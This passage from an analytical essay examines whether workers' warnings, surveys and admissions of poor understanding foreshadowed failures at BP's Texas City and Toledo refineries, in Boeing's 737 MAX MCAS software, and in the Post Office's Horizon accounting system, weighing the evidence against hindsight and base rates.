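On 17 March Parus summarised the survey for all the plant's supervisors, and told them in the same message that safety so far in 2005 "may be the best ever" and that the refinery had made over $1 billion the year before. BP's executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because the rate of personal injuries had improved. That rate mostly reflects falls, vehicle accidents and other mishaps that hurt one person at a time. The refinery's record on process safety, which is the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions, was bad. Leaks and other releases had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Texas City ranked last of 29 Gulf Coast refineries, and 79th of 82 nationally, for how much of the time its equipment was fit to run.

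These figures weaken the case that the survey gave managers information they could not have had otherwise. The managers are also harder to excuse, because they had both the measurements and the testimony. Two months is too short a time to repair a refinery, but some precautions were small enough to take in that time. The CSB found that staff had not acted on reports of faulty instruments in the unit and had not finished checking its instruments before the startup.

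### Five refineries compared

The Telos consultants surveyed only Texas City, so they could compare it only with their experience elsewhere. They said they had never met such "intensity of worry" about catastrophe among the people "closest to the valve". Senior contractors told them of specific hazards that other plants in the area did not have. Both remarks suggest that the fear at Texas City was unusual. But according to HR Specialist's *Survey says half of refineries as dangerous as BP Texas City*, union leaders at 51 American refineries reported that the conditions found at Texas City before the explosion were common across the industry. They answered after the disaster, and a union has reasons to stress hazards. Still, if they were even roughly right, complaints of this kind came from many refineries that did not explode.

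BP's own refineries offer a better comparison. After the explosion, at the CSB's urging, the company set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker. In May 2006 the panel gave workers at all five of BP's US refineries the same anonymous questionnaire, which contained 65 statements about process safety, and 7,451 of 10,298 people answered. The panel judged each site's safety culture from these answers, technical inspections and more than 700 interviews.

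| Refinery | Answered the survey | The panel's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point, Washington | 1,078 of 1,450 | Particularly strong |
| Carson, California | 1,031 of 1,544 | Healthier than most |
| Whiting, Indiana | 1,292 of 2,000 | Mixed, apparently improving |
| Texas City, Texas | 3,467 of 4,553 | Long the poorest, apparently improving |
| Toledo, Ohio | 531 of 751 | Weak |

At Toledo, 49% of operators disagreed that their site avoided cutting corners on process safety under operational pressure, and 52% felt they could not challenge managers' process safety decisions without fear of the consequences. However, the order of the sites depended partly on the question. Half of Texas City's operators agreed that workers sometimes worked around process safety concerns instead of reporting them, compared with 45% at Whiting, 44% at Toledo and 29% at Carson. Among maintenance managers,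 61% at Texas City agreed, compared with 7% to 21% elsewhere.

One survey item came close to measuring lost understanding. At Texas City, 47% of operators said the written operating procedures were out of date, as did 31% at Toledo. Newcomers who rely on an out-of-date procedure will not understand the unit, though other workers still may.

While inspecting Whiting, the panel's consultants also found a hazard that the questionnaire could not have located. Pressure was trapped beside safety valves on a tower, and the consultants considered the hazard imminent. Operators had recorded the abnormal readings in their quarterly logs for two years.

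On 20 September 2022, a fire at the Toledo refinery killed two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. During an emergency, naphtha, a light, highly flammable liquid, escaped from a pressurised vessel and formed a vapour cloud that caught fire. The fire caused about $597 million in damage, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* (2024). Chemistry World reports that more than 3,700 alarms had sounded in the preceding 12 hours, and that BP had investigated a related incident in the same part of the refinery in 2019 but had not put a remedy in place.

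The fire at Toledo is weak evidence that its workers had forecast it, because a fire at Texas City, the other site with a poor reputation, would have seemed equally convincing. If each of the five refineries were equally likely to have the fire, one of those two would have it 40% of the time by chance. If the risk rose with the size of the workforce, the figure would be about 52%, because Texas City was so large. Cherry Point, the highest-ranked site, also had a large fire in February 2012, though nobody died.

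Sixteen years also passed between the survey and the Toledo fire, long enough for staff, equipment and managers to change. The panel collected the answers so that BP would act on them. If BP made the most repairs where workers complained most, the survey could have been accurate in 2006 and still have failed to predict which site would later have a fire.

### Whether answers come before accidents or after them

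Researchers have studied safety climate, meaning employees' perceptions of their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices, in far more than five workplaces. They usually measure it with a questionnaire, so the answers are a form of elicited testimony. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many such studies. Of the personal and workplace factors in the analysis, a group's safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. In most of the studies, though, researchers measured climate and injuries at the same time, so the injuries had often happened before the workers answered.

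The order of survey and accident matters because an accident can change what people say. A crew that has just seen a colleague burned will probably give gloomier answers than it would have a month earlier. If that explains the association between survey answers and accidents, a survey gives no warning beyond what is already in the accident log. This doubt applies to the Telos survey, which followed a year in which three people had died at the site, and to the Baker Panel's survey, which Texas City's workers answered 14 months after the explosion.

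*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies that counted injuries after the survey from those that counted them before it. It also separated the views of groups from those of individuals, which Sharon Clarke had combined in an earlier meta-analysis (2006). The figures below are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means a better safety climate goes with fewer injuries, and one near zero means the two are barely related.

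| Meta-analysis | Injuries after the survey | Injuries before the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke, groups and individuals mixed | −0.33 | −0.22 |
| Beus and colleagues, groups | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues, individuals | −0.28 (one study of 49 workers) | −0.16 |

For groups, past injuries predicted answers slightly better than answers predicted later injuries. Beus and colleagues call the difference "very small", and it rests on about ten results in each direction, with wide margins of error. Clarke had found that answers predicted later injuries better than past injuries predicted answers. The safest reading is that the association runs both ways at about the same strength.

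A correlation of −0.24 is modest. If both measures follow bell curves, about 58% of groups with worse-than-average answers would go on to have more injuries than average, compared with about 42% of groups with better answers. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.4, lower than the ratio of 2 for the invented complaints in the first section. A correlation of −0.29 would raise the 58% only to 59%.

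Even if workers' answers do correlate with later injuries, the reason could be that a dangerous site injures people year after year and its workers have noticed. To find out whether the answers add anything, researchers would have to compare sites with similar accident records but different answers, and neither of these correlations comes from such a comparison. Accident records can also be incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees may leave up to two-thirds of injuries unreported. At Texas City, the March 2005 business plan said that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". Where fear stops injuries from being reported, workers' anonymous answers could be a better guide to a site's dangers than its injury records.

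Answers about managers' commitment to safety predicted later injuries better than the questionnaires as a whole, with a correlation of −0.30. This is relevant to Texas City because the Telos respondents had harshly criticized what their managers rewarded. Answers predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over longer periods, which is another reason to distrust a link across sixteen years at Toledo. When researchers counted only injuries serious enough to report to the US workplace safety regulator, the correlation with later injuries weakened to −0.08, although only two small studies had tested this.

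A newer meta-analysis, *Safety Climate and Safety Outcomes* (2019), describes safety climate as a "robust predictor" of safety outcomes. It examines whether general or industry-specific questionnaires predict better, which is a different question from whether the answers or the injuries came first.

All these meta-analyses deal mainly with injuries to individual workers, the measure that had misled BP's executives. *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) examined events closer to explosions. It matched employees' answers to a 2007 survey with their sites' records of spills, fires and property damage in the year before and the year after. The survey covered 7,728 employees at 62 sites of one multinational manufacturer that handled hazardous chemicals, and some of its 12 statements came from the Baker Panel's questionnaire.

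Their tables contain 144 correlations between agreement with a survey statement and later incidents. Five were statistically significant, while about seven would be expected by chance if the answers predicted nothing. All five involved just two statements, that the site did its routine housekeeping well and that people promptly corrected health and safety problems. Chance results would probably have been spread across more statements. Agreement about housekeeping had a correlation of −0.44 with small fires (under $10,000 of damage) in the following year and −0.40 with small fires in the year before. Its correlation with larger fires in the following year was only −0.08.

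No statement in the survey was about whether employees understood their plant. The closest was about whether the site had systems to prevent out-of-date drawings, and responses to it did not significantly predict any kind of incident. The company had a strong safety record and little variation between sites, so the study could have missed a weak effect. The Toledo fire cost nearly 4,000 times the $150,000 threshold for property damage in the company's most severe category of incident, and even that category had too few incidents for Payne and colleagues to analyse.

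## Boeing 737 MAX: internal messages and a manager's warnings

In May 2020, staff of a US congressional committee interviewed Michael Teal, the former chief project engineer of the Boeing 737 MAX. Their questions came closer to asking about understanding than the chemical company's survey did. By then the airliner had crashed twice, killing 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. On both flights, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Teal agreed that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took ten seconds to react.

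His answer appears in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). It is the plainest admission in the affair that someone responsible for the aircraft had not understood it, and he made it 14 months after the second crash.

### What MCAS did and who understood it

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Thrust could pitch the nose up further and risk a stall, and in one test manoeuvre the control column went slack where regulations required a smooth pull. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor near the nose indicated a high angle of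 attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

The first version worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots had found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, the programme's leaders approved a version that also worked at those speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly. On the Lion Air flight it activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. An earlier MCAS that Boeing had built for an Air Force tanker had more safeguards. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and switched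 off when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

Hours after the programme's leaders approved the redesign, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let Boeing delete MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether Forkner did. Most MAX pilots did not learn that MCAS existed until after the first crash.

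Boeing maintains that it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff saw the new version on test flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a team from NASA and several countries' aviation regulators, explained in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* how the FAA could have received the information without understanding it. In a passage the committee quotes, the team found that details of MCAS had reached "disconnected groups" in fragments, which made it difficult to recognise what the system could do. In 2013, Boeing staff had agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact".

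Boeing still had the team that built MCAS, unlike the owners of Naur's dead programs, but knowledge of the software was divided among aerodynamicists, test pilots, training staff and managers, and perhaps nobody understood all of it.

### The engineers who asked about the sensor

The questions Boeing engineers asked one another between 2012 and 2016 came closest to identifying the fault. In November 2012, one test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Another coped in about four seconds with help. An engineer asked colleagues whether they should design for pilots who would not recognise the problem quickly enough.

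In December 2015 an engineer asked whether the design was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures" or whether something checked the reading. In June 2016, after MCAS had repeatedly undone a test pilot's adjustments in flight, another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS "shuts down immediately". Someone else asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue and was told that it probably was not, though "the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and end up badly out of trim. Attendees at a meeting on 22 June decided that the sensor problem did not require a redesign. Boeing later said that its experts had expected crews to manage with familiar techniques.

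These questions fall between an admission of lost understanding and a defect report. The engineers did not know how the software would behave, but they could name the part that might feed it false data. They got answers within days, and the wrong answers may have settled their doubts. If Boeing had surveyed the same engineers that July, they might well have said they understood MCAS.

The House committee calls the sensor question "remarkably prophetic" and the worry about repeated activation "incredibly prescient". Its staff knew about the crashes when they read the e-mails, so hindsight probably influenced these judgments, as it did those of Fischhoff's students. Still, hindsight cannot explain how closely the questions matched the fault, since they were written more than two years before the accidents and described how both would begin.

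Boeing didn't pass these questions to the FAA, and no rule required it to. Between 2015 and 2018 its engineers recorded the ten-second result in six versions of an internal document, in almost the same words each time. This repetition may have helped make the danger seem acceptable, as in Vaughan's normalization of deviance. Teal learned of the result only while preparing for his interview with the committee's staff.

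### Forkner's simulator messages

In November 2016, eight months after the redesign, Forkner told a colleague in a chat that MCAS was now active at low speed and was behaving wildly in the simulator he had been flying. He added that he had unknowingly misled the regulators. Prosecutors later relied most on this remark, according to the Star-Telegram.

Taken at face value, this message is the closest thing to an admission of lost understanding from before the crashes. Forkner had told the FAA how the system worked and had now learned he was wrong. He named the right system and the right change almost two years before the Lion Air crash, though he did not mention a faulty sensor or predict an accident. He sent the message to one colleague, not to the FAA. Two months later he asked the agency to remove MCAS from another training document.

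Forkner's job gave him a strong reason not to reopen the matter. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to move to the MAX after a short computer course, and he had written in 2014 that if the plan failed, the blame would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders". Simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per aircraft, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* reports that Forkner pressed Lion Air in 2017 to drop its request for such training.

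Prosecutors charged him with fraud, arguing that he had learned of the change to MCAS and concealed it. His lawyers said the message was a complaint about a simulator. They also argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change, according to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*. In their slides about the trial, *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), the defence lawyers at Gerger Hennessy Martin add that the FAA did know about it. An update to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* records that a jury in Texas acquitted him of every remaining charge on 23 March 2022, after deliberating for less than two hours. AviationPros reports that aviation experts had long seen him as a fall guy, and that an FAA test pilot had called the indictment "incorrect and misguided" in a presentation that the defence prepared but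 did not need.

The verdict means prosecutors did not prove fraud, but it does not establish what Forkner meant. If he was only complaining about a simulator, his message is little evidence about the aircraft. Some MAX simulators certainly had faults. In April 2018 Boeing staff wrote that one was pitching its pilot into a stall and that they had been trying to fix it for over six months. But a pilot who had not heard about the redesign could hardly tell a faulty simulator from an accurate copy of the new software. Either way, it would have taken very little effort to have someone check with the engineers who had changed MCAS, and the message gave Boeing a reason to do so.

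Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it used both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. According to Plane & Pilot's *Boeing Test Pilot Found Not Guilty For His Role in MCAS Fiasco*, the company agreed to pay roughly $2.5 billion to defer prosecution, and Forkner was the only individual charged. In November 2025 the judge who had presided over his trial dismissed the criminal case against Boeing at the Justice Department's request, in exchange for a further $1.1 billion from the company in fines, compensation and safety spending.

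### Pierson's warnings about the factory

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the plant in Renton, near Seattle, where Boeing assembled the MAX. On 9 June 2018, less than five months before the first crash, he e-mailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 programme. He wrote that 38 unfinished aircraft stood outside the factory, that the workforce was exhausted, and that employees under schedule pressure were "deliberately or unconsciously circumventing established processes". He feared they would build hidden hazards into the aircraft. He wrote that he was hesitant, "for the first time in my life", about putting his family on a Boeing plane. He asked Campbell to stop the production line until the workers had caught up.

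Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule, but he and Pierson did not meet until July. Pierson told him that the military would stop in such conditions. By Pierson's account, Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept to its production rate, and Pierson took early retirement in August. By the first week of September, the factory was about 31,000 tasks behind, according to a Seattle Times story that the House committee cites.

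After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive and its lawyers, and on 19 February 2019 he wrote to every member of the board. The board did not answer, and the second crash came less than three weeks after that letter. The FAA interviewed him only after members of Congress pressed it to do so.

Pierson had seniority and direct knowledge, and he put his warning in writing and repeated it. It was mainly a complaint about pressure, though it also predicted hidden defects. It did not concern lost understanding or MCAS, which he knew nothing about. The committee found "no evidence" that the production problems he identified had contributed to either crash, though Pierson still wondered whether they had. Stopping the production line would not have corrected the MCAS software, and Boeing had already delivered 162 aircraft with it by late July 2018. Someone who knew only that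 a manager had predicted disaster and that disaster had followed would give his forecast too much credit.

A later failure fits his warning better. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. US accident investigators found that the aircraft had left Renton without the four bolts that should have held the panel. Workers had removed the panel during a repair, and Boeing had no record of the removal. This was the kind of shortcut Pierson had described, but the blowout came five and a half years after his e-mail, and Boeing had since halted and restarted production and changed much of its management. As with the Toledo fire, a longer wait makes it more likely that some accident will seem to match the warning.

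### Jokes, complaints and a survey

The best-known line about the MAX comes from a 2017 chat in which an employee called it "designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys". Many of the other messages came from people working on Boeing's flight simulators in 2018. One counted 180 reported discrepancies in the simulator at London's Gatwick airport. He asked a colleague, "Would you put your family on a MAX simulator trained aircraft? I wouldn't." Another called the whole thing "a bloody joke".

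These staff were reporting defects and complaining about a rushed schedule, mostly in messages to each other. Their doubts were about the simulators, which had little bearing on the crashes because pilots moving from the older 737 did not have to train in one. After the messages became public in January 2020, Boeing apologised for them, said all its MAX simulators were working properly, and put three of Forkner's former co-workers on leave.

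The FAA lets certain Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on its behalf. In November 2016, more than 520 of them answered an internal Boeing survey about undue pressure. According to the House committee, 39% of respondents said they had experienced it, and four-fifths of those had experienced it more than once. They blamed workload, schedules and their double role as Boeing employees and FAA representatives. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, instead emphasised that 97% knew how to report such pressure. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) noted that the regulators' joint review also found "undue pressures" on these employees.

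Like Feynman's poll of engineers, the survey included both calm and worried staff, but it measured pressure rather than understanding. The 39% figure also covers all the representatives, so it doesn't show whether those certifying the MAX felt more pressure than those working on other Boeing aircraft.

After the crashes, Congress required an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture and the way it certified its own aircraft. The panel studied seven surveys, interviewed more than 250 people, and reported in February 2024. It found that senior managers and the rest of the workforce saw the company's safety culture differently. Employees were confused about which reporting channel to use, and some doubted that the channels would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised its certification staff to make retaliation harder, but the panel found that it was still possible through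 pay and the rankings used to choose whom to lay off temporarily. So even in 2024, Boeing's staff might have had many concerns but reported few of them.

### Whether any large programme's files would look the same

The House committee estimated that it gathered about 600,000 pages of documents from Boeing, the regulator, airlines and elsewhere. If only one page in 10,000 contained an alarming remark, its staff would have had 60 to quote. Engineers everywhere joke about their managers, and nobody knows whether such jokes were more common at Boeing, because there is no comparable public collection of chats for an aircraft that did not crash, such as the rival Airbus A320neo. The jokes also did not identify the fault, so the objection succeeds for the mockery.

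The objection is weaker against the engineers' questions, because few programmes are likely to have records that described in advance how two crashes would begin. But specialists also raise specific concerns about parts that keep working. The committee describes three other cases in which managers overruled or disregarded FAA specialists about a Boeing aircraft.

| Objection | Who raised it | What followed |
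|---|---|---|
| MCAS might act on one faulty sensor | Boeing engineers, 2015–16 | Two crashes |
| Batteries in the 787 airliner needed a steel container | An FAA engineer, during certification | Two incidents of fire or smoke in January 2013, then a grounding |
| A bursting MAX engine could cut the rudder cable | At least 18 FAA officials, by 2017 | No accident reported by 2020 |
| Removing copper foil from 787 wings made a fuel fire after a lightning strike more likely | FAA specialists, 2019 | No accident reported by 2020 |

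Two of the four objections preceded a failure. All four named a part and a way it could go wrong, so specificity did not separate the objections that came true from the others. The other two may still have been right, since engines rarely burst and a few years without a failure are weak evidence. The committee chose these cases to criticise the FAA's oversight, so they cannot be used to calculate a likelihood ratio. But it says that formal objections by FAA specialists are fairly rare, which makes them a more promising signal than a complaint that 39% of staff would make.

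The FAA's specialists also missed MCAS. In May 2015 the FAA office that set pilots' training requirements left it off a list of six new systems on the MAX that might call for more training, possibly in a simulator. MCAS was then still the weaker version, and Boeing was describing it as an addition to an older system.

Boeing's files may allow a fairer test. Its test pilots report each problem with an aircraft as a "squawk", which the company tracks until someone resolves it, and one pilot filed a squawk about MCAS in June 2016. The same system presumably holds squawks about aircraft that never crashed, along with the answers engineers gave before anyone knew those aircraft's safety records.

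## Post Office Horizon: programmers' reports on faulty accounting software

Like Boeing's test pilots, the developers of Horizon logged faults one by one. Horizon is the accounting system that the Post Office introduced to British branches from 1999. Its developer, ICL Pathway, was part of ICL, a British computer company owned by Japan's Fujitsu. In September 1998, two of its staff warned that programmers could not be sure of fixing a central part of the system without breaking another part. Managers chose to keep repairing it. Over the next 16 years, courts convicted sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most post offices, over money that Horizon wrongly showed as missing.

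### What Horizon did

The Benefits Agency and Post Office Counters Ltd hired ICL Pathway in May 1996, according to a review for HM Treasury. The agency wanted to stop fraud by requiring customers to present a magnetic-strip card to collect their benefits. The Post Office wanted to replace old systems and keep the income those customers brought in. The agency later withdrew, and Horizon became mainly a system for recording each branch's transactions and calculating how much cash and stock the branch should hold.

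The counter software was called EPOSS (Electronic Point of Sale Service). When a clerk sold a stamp or paid out a pension, EPOSS wrote a message to a store of records on the branch's computer. At the end of each accounting period, a module called the cash account added up these messages. If the software lost the record of a pension payment, the branch would seem to be short by that amount. If it lost the record of a sale, the branch would seem to have too much cash. The Post Office generally required sub-postmasters to make up shortfalls themselves.

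### What the task force found

David McDonnell, a computer science graduate, joined the EPOSS team as deputy development manager around Easter 1998. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *16 November 2022* (2022) contains his testimony and that of Jan Holmes, ICL Pathway's audit manager. McDonnell said that two of the team's eight developers were very capable, two were mediocre but useful, and three or four "just weren't up to it". He found no coding standards, no peer review of code and no usable design documents.

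ICL Pathway called each logged fault a PinICL. By August 1998 so many were outstanding that Terry Austin, who ran software development, agreed to McDonnell's request for a task force to reduce the number to almost zero. Between 19 August and 18 September, the task force closed 166 PinICLs and had 165 left. Testers logged more than 200 new faults in that period, roughly 50 a week, even though they did relatively little testing of EPOSS.

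McDonnell told the inquiry that he had never expected to reach zero. He and other technical staff had been complaining about the code for months, and they used the exercise to present evidence to senior managers. Holmes and McDonnell wrote up the results, which the inquiry has published as *Report on the EPOSS PinICL Task Force* (2001). Holmes drafted the report in September 1998 and gave it a final version number in 2001 as administrative tidying.

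The two authors thought parts of EPOSS were well written, but found that significant sections combined poor design, bad programming and badly thought-out fixes. One programmer had written a function to change the sign of a number, which only requires multiplying it by minus one. McDonnell said that the function gave the right answer, but that he could not trust anything else its author had written. Another passage of code could never run. Even some of the more experienced developers had, on average, a third of their work rejected in testing.

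Most of the document reported known defects, but one passage came close to an admission of lost understanding. Programmers had applied hundreds of fixes to EPOSS, and the passage said there was "no guarantee" that another fix or a new feature could be added without harming the rest of the system. McDonnell later explained that this was because nobody had recorded the reasons for many of the small corrections, so a programmer might find a puzzling line, change it back, and unknowingly undo a repair from months before. This is the inability to explain each part of a program that Naur described, although the EPOSS team may never have fully understood the system to begin with.

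The software's design documents hid the problem because technical writers had produced them by reading the finished code and describing what it did. McDonnell pointed out that such a document can never be wrong, since it is written to match the code. An auditor who checked only whether the documents existed would have found nothing amiss.

Counsel to the inquiry suggested to McDonnell that any system this large contains bugs. He answered that faults should become fewer and milder as a project matures, while those in EPOSS kept coming and grew more complex. He also said that other parts of Horizon had far fewer logged faults and that colleagues in the building treated the EPOSS team as a joke. This is a rare comparison between a component its developers distrusted and others built by the same company at the same time, but it relies on his memory, and he gave no counts for the other components.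 Bad code alone would have been a weak signal, since programmers often leave comments calling their own code poor or temporary, which researchers call self-admitted technical debt.

### Why managers kept the code

Few people saw the task force's findings. Holmes and McDonnell sent them to Austin and to Martyn Bennett, who headed quality and risk, and filed a copy in the company's document library. Holmes said that Austin had commissioned the work and could decide what to do with it. As far as Holmes knew, nobody shared the findings with the Post Office. McDonnell thought that Post Office staff who visited the building could hardly have missed the state of EPOSS, but he conceded that the team's manager was good at keeping the client happy.

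McDonnell considered the cash account beyond repair. According to McDonnell, Austin offered to put him in charge of the EPOSS team soon after the task force ended. McDonnell said he would accept if he could rewrite the cash account, but Austin moved him to another team.

In March 1999 a manager, Chris Humphries, circulated a memo scoring 13 possible improvements to EPOSS. Rewriting the cash account came last. It was rated low for benefit and for the risk of leaving the code alone, and high for cost, the risk of destabilising the product, and the risk of trouble while switching branches to the new version. McDonnell told the inquiry that he would have reversed all five ratings. He said that because EPOSS was modular, programmers could have run a new cash account beside the old one in each branch, compared the results, and removed the old one once the new one was shown to work.

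Holmes wrote about EPOSS again in an October 1999 audit, shortly before the national roll-out. Staff had logged another 996 faults since the task force, or about 19 a week, well below the 50 a week of the previous summer. Managers therefore had some reason to think the software had improved, but the monthly figures in the audit showed no clear decline. Holmes recommended that managers reconsider rewriting EPOSS "in part or in whole".

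Austin replied on 25 November that his staff had carried out a major maintenance exercise, tested more thoroughly and corrected many faults. He said they had also added new features quickly, which he took as proof that they could maintain the product, and he asked Holmes to close the recommendation. Holmes refused without fault statistics and the agreement of Mike Coombs, the programme director, and was still sending reminders the following May. Coombs then wrote that the management team had "accepted the ongoing cost of maintenance rather than the cost of a rewrite". ICL Pathway (2000) recorded the matter as closed in a schedule dated 10 May 2000.

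Managers often have good reason to avoid a rewrite, because new software brings new faults, while at least some faults in the old code are known. But both costs that Coombs compared fell on ICL Pathway. None of the reasons the inquiry heard that day concerned the harm that a wrong cash account could do to the person behind the counter.

### From faulty code to false shortfalls

Holmes and McDonnell predicted in 1998 that EPOSS would become unstable, but not that innocent people would go to prison. The evidence linking the instability to the imprisonments comes mainly from McDonnell's testimony 24 years later.

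He explained that EPOSS had no layer of software to check each message before it went into the branch's records. A programmer fixing one fault could create a new kind of message, which the cash account might then misread or miss. During testing, certain combinations of products made a transaction vanish from the totals. To find out why, developers had to search tens of thousands of messages by hand before the conditions that had caused the fault disappeared.

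Some of this testimony shows signs of hindsight. When counsel asked what concerns he had at the time about the effect on sub-postmasters, McDonnell began, "Well, we're here today, aren't we?" The technical report that might show how he described the cash account in the 1990s is lost. But the March 1999 memo listed both a rewrite of the cash account and better checking of entries as options, so at least the proposals were written down before the roll-out.

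ICL Pathway also had signs that the accounts were going wrong. In July 1999 it was investigating mismatches between the cash account a branch produced and the one the Post Office derived from the branch's individual transactions. These occurred at about 1% of branches each week. If every branch ran the same risk, about 41% would have at least one mismatch in a year. The company said that the cash account was sound and that the occasional transaction had gone missing on its way to the Post Office's central system. McDonnell doubted that the company knew the cause. The inquiry's IT expert, Charles Cipione, said he had found nothing to explain why the company and the Post Office later treated the incident as closed, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry's expert IT witness troubled by his findings*. In early 2000, an ICL Pathway employee was still reporting a growing number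 of faults that caused accounts not to balance.

Errors could also get into prosecution evidence. In one case reported by The Independent, a sub-postmaster noticed in March 2008 that transactions were missing from Horizon. Fujitsu staff restored them remotely a month later, but the data Fujitsu then supplied for his appeal did not show those transactions. Gerald Barnes, a Fujitsu developer, told the inquiry that the error would very probably have stayed hidden if the sub-postmaster had not kept his own paper report.

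Nobody has worked out what share of the false shortfalls came from the code that worried the task force. A rewrite would not have prevented them all. In 2010 the Post Office replaced the original system with a new version, Horizon Online. According to STV News' *Post Office Inquiry*, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the inquiry, found that this version too was "afflicted by bugs" and that Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew it.

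### What the bugs did and what the Post Office did

ICL Pathway's testers also saw false discrepancies. McDonnell said that if a test account came out £2,000 over, a developer inserted a message for minus £2,000 and the test continued. Everyone involved understood that the software was at fault. At a real branch, the Post Office treated the same kind of error as the sub-postmaster's debt and sometimes as evidence of theft.

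Horizon's bugs produced wrong figures, which an accountant could have questioned and corrected. The figures led to bankruptcies and prison sentences only because of how the Post Office acted on them. Sir Wyn draws a similar distinction in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, where he attributes people's suffering to "misplaced reliance" on Horizon's accuracy. In that volume, published in July 2025, he found that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors, but that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

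More than 1,000 people were prosecuted, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*. The Post Office brought more than 700 of the cases. The Independent reported that around 10,000 people were eligible for compensation when Sir Wyn published the volume, and that he expected hundreds more. So roughly nine in ten of them had never been prosecuted. Many had paid false shortfalls from their own money or lost their branches. Sir Wyn saw "a real possibility" that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides. Another 59 people told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide because of their experiences, and ten of them had attempted it.

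The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) summarises the volume's findings on this human harm and on compensation, and its recommendations to the government, the Post Office and Fujitsu. Sir Wyn left how Horizon was built and how the prosecutions were conducted to later parts of his final report. In July 2026, the Inquiry's website still featured Volume 1 and no later volume. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had separately prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters, and its reviews of those cases were behind schedule that month, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). The police, who are investigating possible perjury and perverting the course of justice, announced at the end of November 2026 that they were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines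 collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

About a year before the roll-out, the task force correctly warned that faults would persist and named the component. Managers had far longer to act than BP's managers had at Texas City, and the system was loosely coupled in Perrow's terms, since an account that does not balance can wait while someone investigates. But no single event, such as an explosion or crash, showed that the warning had come true. The harm reached one branch at a time over 16 years, and official records classed much of it as theft by sub-postmasters. A researcher checking the 1998 warning in 2005 might well have counted it as a false alarm. Any study of whether admissions predict failure depends on records of failures, and here the organisations responsible for the system had given the wrong explanation for them.

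### The presumption that computers work properly

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which reviews the law, thought this requirement burdensome and of little use, and Parliament repealed it on the commission's advice. The repeal took effect in April 2000, a few weeks before Coombs closed the question of rewriting EPOSS. Courts then presumed, under an older common-law rule, that a machine was in working order unless someone produced evidence that it was not.

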